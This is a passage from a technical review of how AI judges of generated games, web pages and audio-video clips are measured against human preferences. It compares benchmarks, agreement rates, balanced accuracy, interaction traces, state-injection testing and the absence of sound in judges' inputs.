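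Jolicoeur-Martineau acknowledges that AVR-Eval "has not been directly tested on human preference", so it has no known rate of agreement with people's choices. The 99.09% is the share of obvious failures it rejected and should not be compared with agreement rates such as the 60.4% for AVENUE.

### Newer models and other judges that reward empty output

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of AVR-Eval with a newer omni-modal model. The nearest evidence comes from *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which had vision-language models compare generated videos using sampled frames without sound. The best judge, Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, matched people's choices on 74.35% of pairs, excluding ties.

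Gemini 3.1 was competitive when it scored videos one at a time, but it was more than 10 percentage points behind in the same pairwise test. A capable model can evidently lose a lot of accuracy when the form of the question changes. Replacing Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with a stronger model would probably improve AVR-Eval's descriptions, but it wouldn't repair a faulty extraction rule.

Other judges have rewarded empty output simply because they were never shown it. *WebVR* (2026), a test in which models rebuild web pages from videos, warns that a judge given only the code may award high marks to a page that renders completely blank. The code can look complete and well organised even when one error stops anything from appearing, but a recording would show the blank page immediately.

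Visual evidence does not always help. In *BrowserArena* (2025), GPT-4o compared two AI agents that had carried out the same task on the web. It agreed with people 79% of the time when it received a text record of the agents' actions, and 68% when it also received silent, animated screen captures. With the captures alone, agreement fell to 48%, yet the model reported more confidence in its answers. The test covered only 25 tasks and allowed ties, so the 48% does not show that the model tended to prefer the agent people rejected. As in AVR-Eval, the judge did better when it worked from a written account than when it had to decide from the pictures.

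The safest way to handle the worst failures is to exclude them before judging. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), a test of agents that write code to produce videos, gives a score of zero to any run without a playable video. Its judges, which include Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash with sound, assess only the 1,927 videos that play, and they must answer "unknown" when they lack evidence. A similar rule for games would need to check more than whether the recording plays, because a recording of a black screen is also a playable video. The rule could also reject recordings in which the picture never changes after the start button, but it would need an exception for games such as solitaire that wait for a move.

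## Can a judge tell from a recording whether a program works?

A recording can show that a game runs without showing that its rules work. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a platform game that displays its spikes correctly but lets the player pass through them unharmed. In the paper's tests, a judge that watched video caught about 75% of faulty behaviours, while checks that ran inside the game caught about 94%.

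### What footage leaves out

A recording can reveal the spike fault only if the automatic player lands on a spike. If it jumps over every spike, harmless and deadly spikes produce the same footage. If it lands on one, a judge could notice that nothing happens, but only if an injury would normally be visible, for example as a shrinking health bar. A brief red flash could fall between two frames. An omni-modal judge might hear a cry of pain, but a game can play that sound and leave the player's health unchanged.

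A victory screen can also mislead a judge. Suppose a faulty game displays "You win" after 30 seconds whatever the player does. If an automatic player were running and jumping at that moment, the recording would look like a success. Chen and colleagues guard against this with a check that a single recording doesn't allow. They run the game again with no input, and if it still reaches the goal, they give the first run no credit.

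In the prompt for their own visual judge, they warn that footage "cannot certify" unseen collisions, the exact delay after a key press, or audio, among other things. That judge receives still images, so it couldn't assess sound anyway.

### Executable checks compared with a video judge

An executable check runs the program and inspects its internal state. In the benchmark, coding agents build games modelled on 41 reference games. Each agent must tag the objects that fill standard roles, such as the player and the hazards, and state where the game stores values such as health. To test the spikes, the evaluator's program locates the player and the hazard, detects when they touch, and checks that the player then loses health or respawns. The check works whatever names the code uses for these objects, even if the injury isn't visible on screen.

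To validate the checks, Chen and colleagues used 1,200 behaviours from 100 agent-built games. People had labelled each behaviour as correct or defective, and 748 were defective, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 62% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of working items accepted and the share of faulty items caught, so a judge that rejects everything scores 50%.

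| Method | Working behaviours accepted | Faulty behaviours caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable checks | 90.93% | 94.25% | 92.59% |
| Video judge | 81.41% | 75.40% | about 78.41% |

The percentages imply that the video judge accepted 368 working behaviours and 184 faulty ones, so a third of the behaviours it accepted were faulty. Of the 454 behaviours that the executable checks accepted, 43 were faulty, or about 9%. Both shares would be lower in a set of better games, which would have fewer faults to miss.

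The executable checks had an advantage because the researchers designed them for this kind of behaviour and the games had to supply the tags. A video judge needs neither tailored checks nor tags and can assess any game that someone can record. The judge in this test was a vision-language model, so the result doesn't show how much sound would have helped.

### From single verdicts to a choice between two

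The labels in this test were for single behaviours, but they give an estimate of how well the judge would choose between candidates. The table assumes that the judge labels a working item and a faulty item separately, picks the one it accepts, and picks at random if both get the same label. It also assumes that the judge's errors on the two items are independent.

| Working item | Faulty item | Chance | How often the judge picks the working item |
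|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 61.4% | Always |
| Accepted | Accepted | 20.0% | Half the time |
| Rejected | Rejected | 14.0% | Half the time |
| Rejected | Accepted | 4.6% | Never |

The judge picks the working item 61.4% + ½ × 34.0% = 78.4% of the time, which is the same as its balanced accuracy. This is true in general. If *a* is the share of working items accepted and *c* is the share of faulty items caught, then

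P(picks the working item) = ac + ½[a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c] = (a + c) / 2

The result holds even if the errors are related, although the four chances in the table would then change.

In about a third of pairs, the two labels are the same, so the choice is effectively random. Where the labels differ, the judge is right about 93% of the time (61.4 out of 66.0). An evaluator could keep those verdicts and send the other pairs to a person, which would be safer than forcing a choice every time.

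This result is calculated, not measured on pairs. A measured result could differ because seeing both candidates together might make a fault easier to notice, and because a whole game contains many behaviours. The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the two items works.

### Judging visual quality

Footage is much better evidence of how a game looks than of whether it works. A vision-language model scored 200 gameplay clips against written criteria for each game, and its scores had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.829 with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means both sets of scores rank the clips in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's scores differed from people's by 0.103 on average, so a gap of 0.05 between two clips would mean little.

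A judge that assesses looks well but misses faults may prefer an attractive broken game to a plain working one. Chen and colleagues limit this risk by giving the visual score a weight of only 15% for newly built games. AVR-Eval has no such limit because its criteria have no weights.

### Letting an agent operate the program

A recording is more useful if someone chooses the actions in order to test the program. In Interaction-as-a-Judge, which Chi and colleagues studied, a computer-use agent operates the application and produces an interaction trace. The trace contains the agent's actions, a screenshot after each one and any reasoning it wrote down, but no sound. A judge then reads the trace, usually with the source code.

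There are three ways to choose the actions:

- Step by step: the agent looks at a new screenshot after each action before choosing the next. It can adapt to surprises, but every action requires another call to the model.
- From one advance plan: the agent reads the code, looks at the first screenshot and writes out the whole sequence. This takes a single call, but if an unexpected menu opens, the remaining clicks may land in the wrong places.
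- At random: a simple program clicks visible controls and types into text fields. Games often have few such controls, so there it chooses from a short list of key presses and mouse actions.

Chi and colleagues compared these options on predicting people's votes, and the step-by-step agent did best.

Their software pauses a game while the agent thinks. Each action advances the game by about half a second, so a trace of 30 actions covers roughly 15 seconds of play. People in the voting data spent a median of 188 seconds with the candidates before voting. A fault that appears after a minute could therefore affect a person's vote without appearing in the trace. Even with more time, an agent might not play like a person. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that automated and human playtesters can expose different defects.

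### How well the agent verified requirements

The correctness test used 412 requirements from 222 versions of games that people had built with AI agents. Most came from users' complaints. For example, if a user complained that the player fell through platforms, the requirement was that the player could stand on them. A requirement counted as working if the user confirmed the fix or never raised the complaint again. A model proposed the labels and a person checked them. Of the requirements, 323 were broken and 89 were working.

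A single agent played each game and then judged it, with access to the code and the list of requirements. It marked each requirement as working, broken or unverifiable.

| Method | Working requirements identified | Broken requirements identified | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 91.0% | 63.0% | 77.0% |
| Code and interaction | 92.1% | 71.1% | 81.6% |

Almost all of the improvement came from broken requirements. The agent that played identified about 26 more of them, but only one more working requirement. The agent also caught more broken requirements with a more capable model. It caught 71.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models tested, compared with 68.0% with Terra and 65.2% with Luna, which are weaker models from the same family.

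The 81.6% is not directly comparable with the video judge's 78.41%, because the games and requirements were different and this agent could read the code. Users had also complained about the faults in this test, so it is weaker evidence about faults that are easy to overlook.

### What the asymmetry means for choosing between candidates

The agent usually errs by accepting something broken. If it assessed one working and one broken candidate, each on a single requirement, it would accept both in about 27% of pairs (0.921 × 0.289), assuming that its errors are independent and it never answers "unverifiable".

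If the agent breaks every tie with a coin flip, it picks the working candidate 81.6% of the time. If it breaks ties by appearance instead, and the broken candidate always looks better, it would pick the working one only about 65% of the time (0.921 × 0.711), compared with 57% for the code-only agent. Playing the game helps in both cases, but good graphics can still decide a large share of the results.

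A "broken" verdict is therefore stronger evidence than a "working" one. If half of all requirements were broken, about 10% of the agent's "broken" verdicts would be wrong, compared with 24% of its "working" verdicts. An evaluator could reasonably count a reported fault heavily against a candidate, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the candidate works.

The agent also had the advantage of a list of requirements to check. Chi and colleagues found that discovering broken requirements without a list was difficult, whether or not the agent could play the game. A pairwise judge usually receives only the user's request, so its task is closer to checking without a list. Turning the request into a list of testable requirements before the comparison would probably help.

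### When operating the site made the judge worse

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025) found that an agent that operated websites matched experts' choices less often than models that only inspected them. Experts relabeled 654 pairs of web applications from WebDev Arena using detailed checklists. UI-TARS-1.5, a model for operating screens, tested each site against its checklist, and its scores matched the experts' choice, including ties, on 60.55% of pairs. GPT-4.1 reached 70.34% using code and initial screenshots, and human evaluators reached 84.56%.

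That comparison is unfair to the agent, because it graded one site at a time while GPT-4.1 compared both sites in a pair side by side. When models graded sites separately with the same kind of checklist, GPT-4.1 matched the experts on 65.0% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 66.3%. The agent was still behind, by about five points instead of ten.

A second test helps explain why. Li and colleagues gave the models 502 tasks, such as clicking a tab and checking that the right page opened. People had found that 279 worked and 223 did not. The table below includes the share of faults caught, calculated from these counts and the published precision and recall.

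| Judge | How it checked | Working tasks accepted | Faults caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Operated the site | 70.3% | about 81% | about 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | Read the code | 90.0% | about 56% | about 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Read the code | 93.5% | about 49% | about 71% |

The agent caught far more faults, but it also rejected 30% of the tasks that worked. It sometimes misread the screen or failed to navigate a site, and then reported the problem as a fault in the site. In a choice between two candidates, this would penalise sites with controls that the agent had trouble using, even if people could use them easily. The models that read the code often accepted broken features because the code looked right.

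Checklists also caused problems. One required a row for rating "Demonstration", but the row was labeled "Presentation" on the page. A person accepted it, while both the agent and a language model rejected it, even though they were instructed to accept equivalent features.

Li and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches by passing an interactive requirement if either the agent or the code-reading model accepted it. Agreement with the experts rose to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a gain of only about eight pairs each. This rule can correct the code-reading model when it rejects a working feature, but not when it accepts a faulty one. A rule that also gave weight to faults the agent clearly demonstrated might raise agreement further.

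The agent that Chi and colleagues tested a year later rejected only about 8% of working requirements. It used a newer model and could read the code as well as play, so it had more ways to tell a missing feature from one it had failed to operate. But the two tests used different programs, so easier tasks could explain part of the improvement.

### Starting the game in the right state

Some faults appear only late in a game. An agent that checks a boss fight by playing has to survive until it reaches the boss. Jia, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *GameGen-Verifier* by changing the state of the running game, which they call state injection. Their system reads the source code, places the boss and the player in the arena, and sets the player's health and quest progress. It then carries out a few actions and compares the result with the specification.

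Each test has a starting state, a short sequence of actions and an expected result. A test for the spikes might place the player one step away with three units of health and press the right arrow key, after which the health should fall to two. A vision-language model judges the screenshots and logs, and a program checks the game's internal values where it can.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 100 generated browser games, comparing the results with the majority verdict of three experts who had played each game. Their best version agreed with the experts on 92.2% of the specification's requirements, while an agent that had to play through the games agreed on 58.8%. State injection took about seven minutes per game on average, and the playing agent took about two hours.

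The 92.2% accuracy overstates how well state injection caught faults. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 81% of the requirements worked, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored about 81%. State injection accepted every working requirement but caught only about 59% of the failing ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 80%.

The playing agent's 58.8% counts every "unverified" answer as an error. The agent confirmed fewer than half of the working requirements, but it wrongly passed only about 7% of the failing ones, compared with about 41% for state injection.

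Much of this difference comes from how each method treats requirements it has not properly tested. State injection passes a requirement unless a failed test counts against it. The playing agent can leave a requirement unverified. The visual judge used by Chen and colleagues must give a low score when the footage doesn't show that a game meets a criterion. The same missing evidence can therefore raise a candidate's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. For a fair comparison, an evaluator should record untested requirements as unknown for both candidates and try to test them again.

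State injection also needs the source code, and Jia and colleagues have tested it only on games that run in a browser. Placing the player next to the boss doesn't show that the player can get there. If a locked door blocks the way, only a separate test of the door will reveal it.

AVR-Eval could use some of these methods. Its guidelines already require a labelled start button, and they could also require labels for the player, the hazards and values such as health. Executable checks could then remove games with broken rules before the omni-modal judge compares the rest on graphics, sound and apparent fun. The evaluator would need to verify the labels, because the same model would write both the game and its labels. For example, a game could lower a value labelled "health" every time the player touches a spike but never let the player die.

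## How often do judges agree with people about games and web pages?

On ordinary votes from Code Arena, the best judges pick the same application as the user about 70% of the time. Studies with clearer differences between the candidates, or with more careful human labels, mostly report 75% to 91% agreement. These judges worked from pictures, text and code, without sound.

### Votes by Code Arena users

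Chi and colleagues ran the largest test, on 6,858 pairs of applications from July 2026, including 1,288 pairs of games. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the user's vote on 65.6% of pairs when it received only the request and the code. Adding a screenshot of each landing page raised this to 67.6%, and adding the trace of a computer-use agent operating each application raised it to 69.1%. The total gain of 3.5 points amounts to about 240 pairs, and more than half of it came from the screenshots.

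GPT 5.6 Luna's agreement with people did not differ significantly between any of the versions. Chi and colleagues suspect that this model relies on its skill with code and makes poor use of images. An evaluator who adds recordings to a judge's input should therefore check whether they change its agreement with people.

The researchers also trained a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score outputs. They started from Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, and used 20,160 earlier votes from the same site. For the version with interaction traces, the paper's introduction gives a rise in agreement from 68.2% to 70.2%, but the results section gives 70.8%.

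The two figures probably come from models given different amounts of code. The researchers trained some models on the full source and others on the main file alone, and they report 69.7% for a model that received only the full source. The 68.2% would then be for a model that received only the main file. If so, adding traces gained two points over the main file alone but only about one point over the full source alone. The second gain may be smaller because about 60% of the inputs with full source and traces reached the model's length limit.

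In a separate experiment on 3,327 pairs of games, a reward model given only code agreed with 68.62% of votes. Adding the agent's actions and written reasoning from the trace barely changed this (68.66%), but adding the trace's pictures instead raised it to 70.21%. In another version without code, a few frames of play supplied most of the benefit. Agreement rose from 64.37% with one frame to 67.84% with four and 69.29% with 26.

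Interaction helped most with simulations, where it added an average of 2.8 points over code and a screenshot, and with games, where it added 1.7. The judges received no sound in any version, because the traces consist of screenshots and text. Gemini 3 Flash can take video, but the researchers made its videos from the same screenshots.

### How the filters change the figures

The 69.1% covers only pairs in which both applications built and their code differed by more than 5%. Chi and colleagues also removed all ties, as well as votes from users who had spent less than one minute or more than ten with the applications.

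Excluding ties raises the agreement rate. On the older WebDev Arena, about 26% of votes were ties. If the share were the same here, a judge that always named a winner and matched 69.1% of the votes that weren't ties would match about 51% of all votes (0.74 × 69.1%).

Ties are also common when people compare games. In *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026), ten people each compared 20 pairs of games from two game-building systems, and 59 of their 200 answers were "no preference". A judge that had to pick a winner could have matched at most 141 of the 200 answers, or 70.5%.

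Removing failed builds probably lowers the judge's agreement with people, because a page that doesn't load is easy to reject. If one pair in ten had contained a failed build and the judge had got all of those right, its agreement would have been about 72% instead of 69%. The size of the real effect is unknown because the paper gives no results for the pairs it left out.

### Corrected votes and wide gaps

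*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement, 85.3%, on 197 pairs from an internal copy of Code Arena at Tencent. An agent explores each application for up to 100 steps, while a program shows it which parts of the code have not yet run. Models then score the application's appearance, its ease of use and how well it meets the request, using screenshots, page content and a record of the agent's actions, but no sound. The application with the higher total wins.

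The labels probably explain part of the difference from Chi and colleagues' result. Six annotators reviewed the original votes and corrected those they considered careless. If 15% of the original votes had been wrong, a judge that matched 85.3% of the corrected votes would have matched only about 75% of the originals (0.853 × 0.85 + 0.147 × 0.15). The sample is also small, so the 85.3% could easily be five points too high or too low.

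Agreement depended heavily on how far apart the two scores were. The gaps below are standardised to put the different scores on a common scale.

| Gap between the two scores | Pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

An evaluator could send the 65 closest pairs to a person and keep the judge's verdicts on the other 132, which matched people's verdicts 90.9% of the time.

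Among the 50 pairs with the widest gaps, the judge and the person disagreed only once. The person chose an application that had a polished interface but crashed when used for its main purpose, and the judge chose a plainer-looking one that worked. Whether this counts as an error by the judge depends on whether the goal is to predict people's votes or to identify working software.

Simpler judges agree with people less often. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for predicting which of two programs people will prefer, states in one of its prompts that its starting judge agrees with people about 60% of the time. The programs include web pages and games, but the prompt describes them as code and doesn't mention sound.

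### Games rated by people who played them

A vote records which of two games someone preferred, but not by how much. *AAAWorld* (2026) has far more detailed human data. In that study, coding models built small 3D browser games, each based on a commercial game such as *Planet Zoo*. Raters read about the commercial game, watched footage of it and played the generated version, typically for a little over a minute. They then scored the generated version from 0 to 100 for how much of the original's quality it achieved.

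The researchers chose 63 raters from more than 1,000 volunteers and hid which model had built each game. After removing 342 outlying submissions, they had 11,794 ratings of 979 playable versions, with at least ten per version. The average score was about 40.

The reliability of these averages was 0.727. Roughly 73% of the variation in average scores therefore reflected differences between the games, and the rest came from who happened to rate them. This figure is for an average of about 12 ratings. The reliability of a single rating follows from a standard formula, where R is the reliability of the average and k is the number of ratings:

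single-rating reliability = R / (k − (k − 1)R) = 0.727 / (12.05 − 11.05 × 0.727) ≈ 0.18

One player's score is thus weak evidence of how good a game is. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that two raters put two random games in the same order is

P(same order) = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

With r = 0.18, this is about 56%. With r = √0.18, a judge that knew each game's true average would match one rater about 64% of the time. Real voters would probably agree more often, because a strict person is strict about both games. Even so, the calculation suggests that much of the disagreement on Code Arena, where each pair has one voter, may come from differences between people.

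Agreement can look much higher on a narrower question. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-9B to rate how far an AI agent had got in a game, based on frames sampled once a second. The model's rating was within one level of a person's 90.4% of the time, while two people's ratings were that close 93.0% of the time. The scale had only five levels, so random ratings would be within one level about half the time. An agent's progress is also easier to observe than whether a game is good.

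### Why a judge can order games well and score them badly

*AAAWorld* used its human ratings to test automatic reviewers, some trained on those ratings and others "frozen", meaning without such training. There were two tests, both without sound. In the first, each reviewer scored a game from 16 still frames of a person playing it. In the second, the reviewer had to play the game.

The table below gives each reviewer's average error on the 100-point scale and share of clear pairs ordered correctly. A pair is clear if both games were made for the same request and their human scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference. For example, if each score had a standard error of three points, the gap would have to exceed about eight points. The development and test sets each contain games modelled on 25 commercial titles.

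| Reviewer | What it scored | Error, test | Clear pairs, development | Clear pairs, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, frozen | A person's play | 30.47 | 72.10% | 77.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, frozen | A person's play | 24.82 | 82.01% | 76.34% |
| GRA-35B, trained | A person's play | 7.45 | 83.26% | 77.42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, frozen | Its own play | 34.62 | 52.15% | 61.42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, frozen | Its own play | 35.85 | 64.81% | 54.01% |
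| GRA-GRPO-9B, trained | Its own play | 7.85 | 71.67% | 69.75% |

On the test games, the trained reviewer's scores were far more accurate than the frozen models' scores, but it was hardly better at ordering pairs, beating GPT-6 Astra by about one percentage point. That is roughly two pairs if this test had about as many clear pairs as the self-play test, which had 162. On the development games, the 35B model's ordering accuracy was 11 points higher with training, so training may still help with ordering.

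An error that affects both candidates equally, such as a strict rater's tendency to give low marks, cancels out in a comparison. A frozen model can therefore be useful for choosing between two games even if its scores mean little on their own.

*GameAnything* (2026) reports a similar result for 40 games that people had also scored. A judge that combined screenshots with data from the running game scored them an average of 4.5 points lower than people did. A fuller procedure with separate playtesting reduced the gap to 1.4 points, but the correlation with human scores stayed at 0.87.

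A low average error can also be misleading, because a reviewer that is useless for choosing between games can still achieve one. The published gains in *AAAWorld* imply that first-round scores on 15 of its tasks had a standard deviation of about 9 to 11 points. If the test set has a similar spread, a reviewer that gave every game the average score would have an average error of only about 7 to 9 points, close to the trained reviewer's 7.45.

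All of these reviewers scored one game at a time, and the researchers then checked which score was higher. The results support using a judge to rank games, but they don't show whether it would do better if asked to choose between two games directly.

When a judge scores each candidate separately, the scale also has to be fine enough, because coarse scores often tie and a tie can't match a vote for either candidate. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) tested a vision-language model, without sound, on 200 pairs from WebDev Arena that had a clear winner. Agreement with people was 43.3% higher when the model scored several qualities than when it gave a single score from 1 to 10.

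### Judges that play, and automatic checklists

Reviewers did worse when they played the games themselves. The same frozen 35B model ordered 77.16% of clear test pairs correctly when judging from a person's play, but 54.01% when judging from its own, which is little better than guessing. On the development games the drop was smaller, from 72.10% to 64.81%. The scores probably fell because a clumsy player never reaches the parts of a game that make it good or bad.

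Chi and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. When they kept their trained reward models unchanged but used recordings from an agent they consider weaker, agreement with voters on games fell by about three points. Better players may close the gap, but because of the cost, the *AAAWorld* researchers did not have GPT-6 Astra play and review games.

GPT-6 Astra ran an automatic checklist on each game. It operated the game in a browser and tested 41 items, such as whether the keys responded and whether the game could restart. Across the 979 playable versions, the checklist scores had a rank correlation of only 0.174 with human ratings. Among the 715 versions that scored at least 80 on the checklist, the correlation was 0.025, or practically none.

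The checklist mostly tests whether a game runs, so it is useful for removing broken games but a poor way to choose between working ones. These games had already passed six basic checks for faults such as a blank screen, and people care about other things once both games run. In a statistical analysis of the human ratings, playability had the strongest link with the overall score, ahead of visual quality, feedback and stability.

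### Web pages with a design to match

In *WebVR*, models rebuild a web page from a video, and the judge decides how closely each attempt matches the original. This question is easier because the original serves as a right answer. Five design experts compared pairs of attempts for 50 pages. The table shows how often, on average, three AI judges agreed with the experts' consensus, with and without a detailed list of yes-or-no criteria for each page.

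| What the judge received | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

With criteria, video gave only four more correct judgements out of 150 than code, which is too few to show that video is better. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, did better with code (76%) than with video (68%). The case for using both is stronger, since together they gave 11 more correct judgements than video alone.

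The criteria affected agreement with people more than the type of evidence did. Adding code to the video slightly lowered agreement when the judge had no criteria. The criteria gave the judge specific things to look for, such as whether a menu stayed in place or a button changed colour.

The paper's headline figure of 96% is for the best judge, Kimi-K2.5, which agreed with the experts on 48 of 50 pairs when given code, video and criteria. The average of 86.7% is a safer estimate for another model. Both figures apply only to judging copies of a known design. The recordings show scrolling and hover effects, and the paper describes no use of sound.

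### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

A judge can be unreliable on single pairs and still rank models well. *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement with people on both single pairs and model rankings, and the two percentages are easy to confuse. Its judge receives the code, a checklist and three screenshots taken before, during and after a scripted interaction, but no sound.

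Engineers with front-end experience scored the work of six models on 280 requests, and the median score for each piece of work determined which of two pieces was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the engineers' scores on 90.95% of single pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, given the same evidence, agreed on only 71.34%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when it had both screenshots and code. It scored 79.06% without images, 87.10% with one screenshot and 90.95% with three. With images but without the code, it scored 74.94%.

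These pairs were probably easier to judge than those from Code Arena, because the median of several experts is steadier than one user's vote, and six models of different ability will often produce work of clearly different quality.

The other figure, 94.4%, compares the benchmark's ranking of models with the ranking from WebDev Arena. It measures how far each model moves between the two lists:

ranking consistency = 1 − (sum of all differences in rank) / (largest possible sum)

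With 12 models, for example, the largest possible sum is 72. If two pairs of neighbours swap places, the differences add up to 4 and the consistency is 94.4%. Two random rankings would score about 34% on average, whereas guessing on pairs gives 50%, so the 94.4% and the 90.95% are on different scales.

A judge's ranking of models is more reliable than its verdicts on individual pairs, because errors on individual pairs can average out. Suppose people prefer model A's work to model B's on 60% of requests, and a judge matches people 75% of the time, with errors that favour neither model. The judge will prefer A on 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55% of requests. Over 1,000 requests, A will almost certainly come out ahead, even though the judge will disagree with people on roughly 250 of them.

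Liu and colleagues found the same kind of match between rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.890 between their order for 17 models and Code Arena's. If the judge consistently favours one model's style, averaging over even 1,000 requests won't remove that error. Averaging also doesn't help someone choosing between just two versions of one game.

### The missing sound

People who voted on Code Arena could hear any sound an application played, but the judges could not use it. This matters most for games that depend on sound, because 16 silent frames can't show whether a rhythm game's beat matches its action. Of the 1,001 commercial games in the *AAAWorld* collection, 26 are music and rhythm games.

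None of the studies with human preferences for games or web pages gave the judge a soundtrack. AVR-Eval is the only judge of games that receives sound, but Jolicoeur-Martineau tested it on broken, mislabelled and human-made content, not against people's votes.

The closest test with sound is *VibeVideoBench*, but it uses videos that viewers can't interact with. People compared pairs of videos, and three sets of AI judges scored each video separately. The judges' average scores agreed with people's choices on 73.3% of pairs, excluding ties. Agreement was 63% when the two videos' scores were less than 0.2 apart on a five-point scale and 86% when they were at least 0.5 apart.

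One of those judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also reached 73.3% on its own, but it gave both items the same score in 46% of the pairs on which people had a preference, so its figure covers only the other 54%. The averaged scores tied on only 6%, so their 73.3% is a much stronger result.

Missing sound may have affected people more than it affected the judges. GPT-5.6 Sol left the audio track out of 48 of its 213 playable videos, and the judges preferred this system's videos 16 percentage points more often than people did. The judges took marks off for missing sound mainly under audio quality, which is one of five equal parts of the total, while a person may reject a silent video however good it looks.

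It is still unknown how much leaving out sound reduces a judge's agreement with people about games. An evaluator could measure this by giving an omni-modal judge the same recordings with and without the soundtrack, then comparing how often it agrees with people who had played the games with the sound on. The traces from Chi and colleagues are silent, so the evaluator would need new recordings with sound, made at normal speed.

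## How often do they agree with people about finished clips with sound, and how much does the method matter?

Kim and colleagues tested omni-modal judges on edited clips. The best judge agreed with people on 67.0% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other on 71.1%. *ORAV* (2026), which used a more elaborate procedure, reached 86.08% agreement on the pairs it decided. The two studies used different clips and counted different pairs, which probably explains much of the gap, but the procedure matters too. In tests of ORAV's procedure, a better prompt added about seven points, and changing the model and evidence added about ten.

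These results are for finished clips, which play the same way every time. Nobody has to operate them, so the recording doesn't depend on a player's skill.

### Scoring nine qualities one at a time

*Omni-Judge* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely scores from the omni-modal model Qwen3-Omni followed people's. Sora 2 and Veo 3 each made one clip of eight to ten seconds for each of 300 requests that users had written for video generators. Six PhD students rated the clips from 1 to 5 on nine measures. Qwen3-Omni scored the same measures with a separate prompt for each, and received only the inputs that the measure required. For example, it received only the sound to judge audio quality, and the picture and sound without the request to judge timing.

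The researchers also ran older automatic metrics on the clips. ImageBind, CLAP and ViCLIP turn pictures, sound or text into lists of numbers and measure how similar two lists are. Synchformer estimates how far the sound is out of sync with the picture.

The table shows how well each method's scores matched people's, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of clip pairs that the two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties. A value of 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Without ties, a value of 0.292 would mean the same order on about 65% of pairs. Each "older metric" column gives the best result among the older metrics for that measure.

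| Measure | Sora 2, judge | Sora 2, older metric | Veo 3, judge | Veo 3, older metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound fits the request | 0.292 | 0.124 | 0.224 | 0.229 |
| Picture fits the request | 0.142 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Sound, picture and request fit together | 0.139 | 0.070 | 0.203 | 0.216 |
| Sound fits the picture | 0.110 | 0.161 | 0.146 | 0.241 |
| Timing of sound and picture | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.224 |
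| Video quality | 0.020 | 0.064 | −0.041 | 0.070 |
| Audio quality | 0.161 | none | 0.090 | none |
| Visual appeal | 0.200 | 0.271 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Appeal of the sound | 0.253 | 0.233 | 0.129 | 0.253 |

With 300 clips, each value has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so a gap of less than about 0.1 could be chance.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the judge is strong on meaning. It beat the older metrics on Sora 2's clips on all three measures that involve the request, but on Veo 3's clips the older metrics did about as well or slightly better. ImageBind did better than the judge on both generators' clips at assessing whether the sound fitted the picture. The judge's advantage on meaning may therefore not carry over from one generator to another.

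The weakness on fast detail is more consistent. The judge's scores for video quality had almost no relation to people's. On Veo 3's clips, its scores for timing were far less useful than Synchformer's. It also scored timing too high, averaging 4.4 for Sora 2 and 4.3 for Veo 3, while people averaged 3.4 and 3.6. Liang and colleagues attribute both weaknesses to the low frame rate of the model's input.

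Sampling more frames per second did not reliably improve agreement with people. For a version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before it answers, agreement on video quality was highest at three frames per second, but only 0.126 for Sora 2 and 0.047 for Veo 3. Liang and colleagues suspect that the model uses extra frames poorly because it was trained on low frame rates. Anyone judging games with this model should therefore test for stutter and late sound effects separately.

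The judge's average scores were more reliable than its scores for single clips. The judge gave the higher average score to the same generator as people did on seven of the nine measures, the exceptions being timing and the appeal of the sound. However, people rated the two generators almost equally on some of the measures.

These correlations compare clips that answer different requests. A judge usually has to choose between two clips for the same request, and it could do that well even if its scores are hard to compare across requests.

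### Choosing between edited clips

AVENUE, the benchmark from Kim and colleagues, comes closer to that task. Each test gives an editing system a short clip and an instruction, such as adding thunder to the sound while leaving the picture alone. A good edit makes only the requested change. To help the judge check this, each test includes a human-verified note of what should change and what should stay the same.

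For the comparison with people, 13 evaluators ranked the results of several editing systems on 60 edits, which gave 260 pairs. The judges, however, mostly scored one edit at a time. The researchers turned those scores into choices as follows:

1. If one edit scored higher, it won.
2. If the scores were equal, the judge compared the two edits directly, once in each order.
3. If it chose the same edit both times, that edit won. Otherwise, the pair was left out of that judge's results.

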